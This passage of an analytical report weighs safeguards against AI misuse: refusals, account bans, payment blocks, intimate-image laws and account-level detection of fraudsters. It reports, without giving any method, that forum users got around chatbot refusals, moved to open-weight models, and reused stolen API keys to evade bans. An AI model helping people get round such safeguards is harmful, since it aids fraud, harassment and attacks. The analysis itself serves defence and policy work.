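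The sellers, who had an income to protect, were back within a day or two. Many of their customers didn't come back, though some must have found other booters. Even a small obstacle put customers off. After PayPal stopped handling payments for booters, only 11% of one large booter's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. The booter probably remained profitable anyway.

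### Refusals, bans and payments

People who misuse AI casually probably behave like the booters' customers. The number of Grok images fell sharply when X began charging for the feature, and few of its free users probably learned to run an image model at home. Nobody seems to have tracked what people did after a refusal, so we can't tell how many gave up and how many found another app.

More determined people also found refusals a nuisance. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members had some early success getting around mainstream models' safeguards, but after late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. Many turned to open-weight models on their own computers, where a method keeps working because nobody updates the model. These models were slower, needed more equipment and gave worse results. Hughes and colleagues conclude that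 safeguards make misuse difficult enough to hold it back on a large scale, but can't deter a motivated attacker.

Their data end in July 2026. By November, Britain's cyber security agency was citing cheap, capable open models as a reason for the rise in AI-assisted attacks. The friction that forum members complained about depended on the freely available models being much worse, which now seems less true for hacking.

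A safeguard deters someone less if, each time they get around it, they can use the AI many times before having to do so again. Suppose getting past a refusal takes five hours, worth $50, and has to be repeated every week. Someone who wants one picture, worth $15 to them, will give up. A fraudster who runs 5,000 AI conversations a week and earns 50 cents from each takes in $2,500, so the $50 hardly matters.

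If the company also bans each account after 100 conversations, and a new account costs $20, the fraudster needs 50 accounts a week, which cost $1,000, or 40% of the takings. If the bans come before the 40th conversation, the accounts cost more than the conversations earn. So refusals work best against people who want to do something once, and quick bans against people who need volume. A stalker who sends 30 messages to one woman might never trigger a ban based on volume.

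Bans seem to cause offenders some trouble. Hughes and colleagues describe a lively trade in chatbot accounts, along with requests for help avoiding bans. In 2026, they also saw more sellers offering fake access to Claude, so people who lose an account risk being cheated when they replace it. But some criminals avoid this trouble by stealing access. Anthropic reports that one attacker used a victim company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such cases, the company that owns the key has the best chance of noticing the misuse.

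Banks can block payments regardless of which AI model a fraudster uses. Collecting and laundering money limits many frauds more than talking to victims does, so a bank that stops a transfer may do more good than a chatbot that refuses to write romance scam messages. But the booter evidence only partly applies to fraud, because a teenager who can't use PayPal may lose interest, while a fraudster will coach a victim through another way to pay.

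Safeguards may attract hackers who enjoy getting past obstacles. Forum members discuss ways around AI refusals with some relish, and their methods grew more elaborate in 2026 as companies blocked the easier ones. Refusals still take up these hackers' time, but working on a puzzle is part of what they want. Companies might do better to pay them for reporting weaknesses.

States are the hardest to deter. Anthropic says that sophisticated, persistent groups continually test its safeguards. The surveillance system in Mali and the Yemeni weapons cell's simulation toolkit could keep running after a ban. A ban may still delay a state and push it towards a weaker model, but Anthropic can then no longer see what the state is doing.

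Detection may be more useful than refusal against spies, because spies have more to lose from exposure than fraudsters do. Anthropic says it shares intelligence from the cases in its report with authorities and other companies where appropriate. That could help possible victims protect themselves, even if the spies switch to another model.

Safeguards against attackers who want mass casualties need to meet a stricter standard. Stopping nine out of ten people from making fake nudes prevents a great deal of harm, but refusing nine out of ten requests for help with a biological weapon may achieve little if the same person can ask ten times.

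### Laws on intimate images

Governments have gone furthest with fake sexual images, by punishing the people who post them and putting duties on the companies that host them. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown. It includes AI-made pictures, which it calls "digital forgeries" (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). People who post such images can face criminal penalties (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

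Since 19 May 2026, after a year to prepare, platforms have had to give victims a way to request removal of an image, and to remove it and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*, 2026). The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these rules and has opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply. Each violation can cost a company up to $53,088.

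The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, saying they appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. A seller charging the 2023 forum price of a dollar a picture would have to sell more than 53,000 pictures to pay for one violation, so the penalty could matter a good deal to a business that the FTC can reach. Anonymous forum sellers have less to fear. We can't tell from the number of complaints or letters whether people are making fewer such images. In November, Virginia and Oregon went further and sued over Grok's images.

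The law probably affects offenders differently depending on what they want. Someone who posts an image to humiliate a woman loses part of the reward when the platform removes it. But a picture of a classmate can go round a school in an hour, long before a 48-hour removal deadline. A removal rule doesn't affect a person who makes images for private use. An extortionist's threat may become slightly weaker if victims know that platforms must remove the images.

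The rule about identical copies is also less useful against AI images than against a leaked photograph. A harasser can generate a new picture of the same woman in seconds, and it won't match the one the platform removed. She may then have to report each picture separately. The EU's new ban on nudification tools acts earlier, on the tool itself, so it applies whatever the user meant to do with the picture.

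Many of the users are young, so adverts like the British ones could be a cheap addition. A teenager who searches for a nudify app could see a notice that posting the result is a crime. Because results in other countries are mixed, such a campaign should start in some places before others so that researchers can measure its effect.

### Can a developer tell what someone wants?

Matching a safeguard to a motive requires knowing what a user wants, and developers rarely do. A fraudster, a novelist and a man courting a woman abroad may all ask for the same affectionate message in Portuguese. A security tester and an extortionist may ask for the same code. Stated reasons don't help much, since a criminal can give an innocent one. In the British government's test of fraud questions, changing the stated purpose affected the answers far more than changing the type of person asking.

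A broad safeguard may also work without any knowledge of motive. Clarke credits baggage screening with virtually eliminating aircraft hijackings, and screeners didn't need to know whether a passenger wanted money, asylum or publicity. Developers also gain little by asking about motive when hardly anyone has a good reason for a request. For example, an image tool that won't undress real people stops pranksters, jealous ex-partners and sellers.

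Misuse is hard to screen for when nearly all requests of that kind are innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask a model to translate affectionate messages and 100 of them are fraudsters. A check catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 fraudsters and 9,999 innocent people, so acting on the flags would mostly punish legitimate users.

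Looking at the whole account changes the odds. A fraudster may also send the same story to dozens of people, or keep notes on how much each of them earns. If each further sign is as accurate as the first and independent of it, the numbers improve quickly:

| Signs required | Fraudsters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
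| Two | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 99% |

Real signs overlap, so the improvement would be smaller. A matchmaking agency, for example, might show all three. But the principle explains why companies investigate accounts as well as filter requests. Anthropic summarised the behaviour of each account in a sample it had banned for cyber misuse, and used the results to update its automated checks for the highest-risk users. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic says investigators identify who is behind the activity "where the evidence allows".

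An account shows a user's behaviour more clearly than their motive. Motive is visible only sometimes, as when the advertising firm's fake news sites took opposite political sides. Anthropic uses the ability to direct many agents to pick out dangerous accounts, but actors with any motive could have that ability.

Safeguards could also depend on the type of harm, which is easier to observe than motive. Kelley and colleagues question uniform rules and argue for different measures in child safety, scams, harassment, elections and extremism, because the harms and the scale of the attackers' operations differ. A dating app can limit how many strangers a new account contacts without deciding whether its owner is motivated by greed or loneliness. This approach keeps much of the benefit of considering motive without guessing about individuals.

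Account-level checks can miss offenders who spread their work over many accounts, use stolen keys, or run open-weight models. The checks also require a company to examine what its users have written over weeks or months. A stalker might stand out because he keeps writing about one private person, but so might a worried parent or someone grieving. Finding him would mean searching the intimate conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong.
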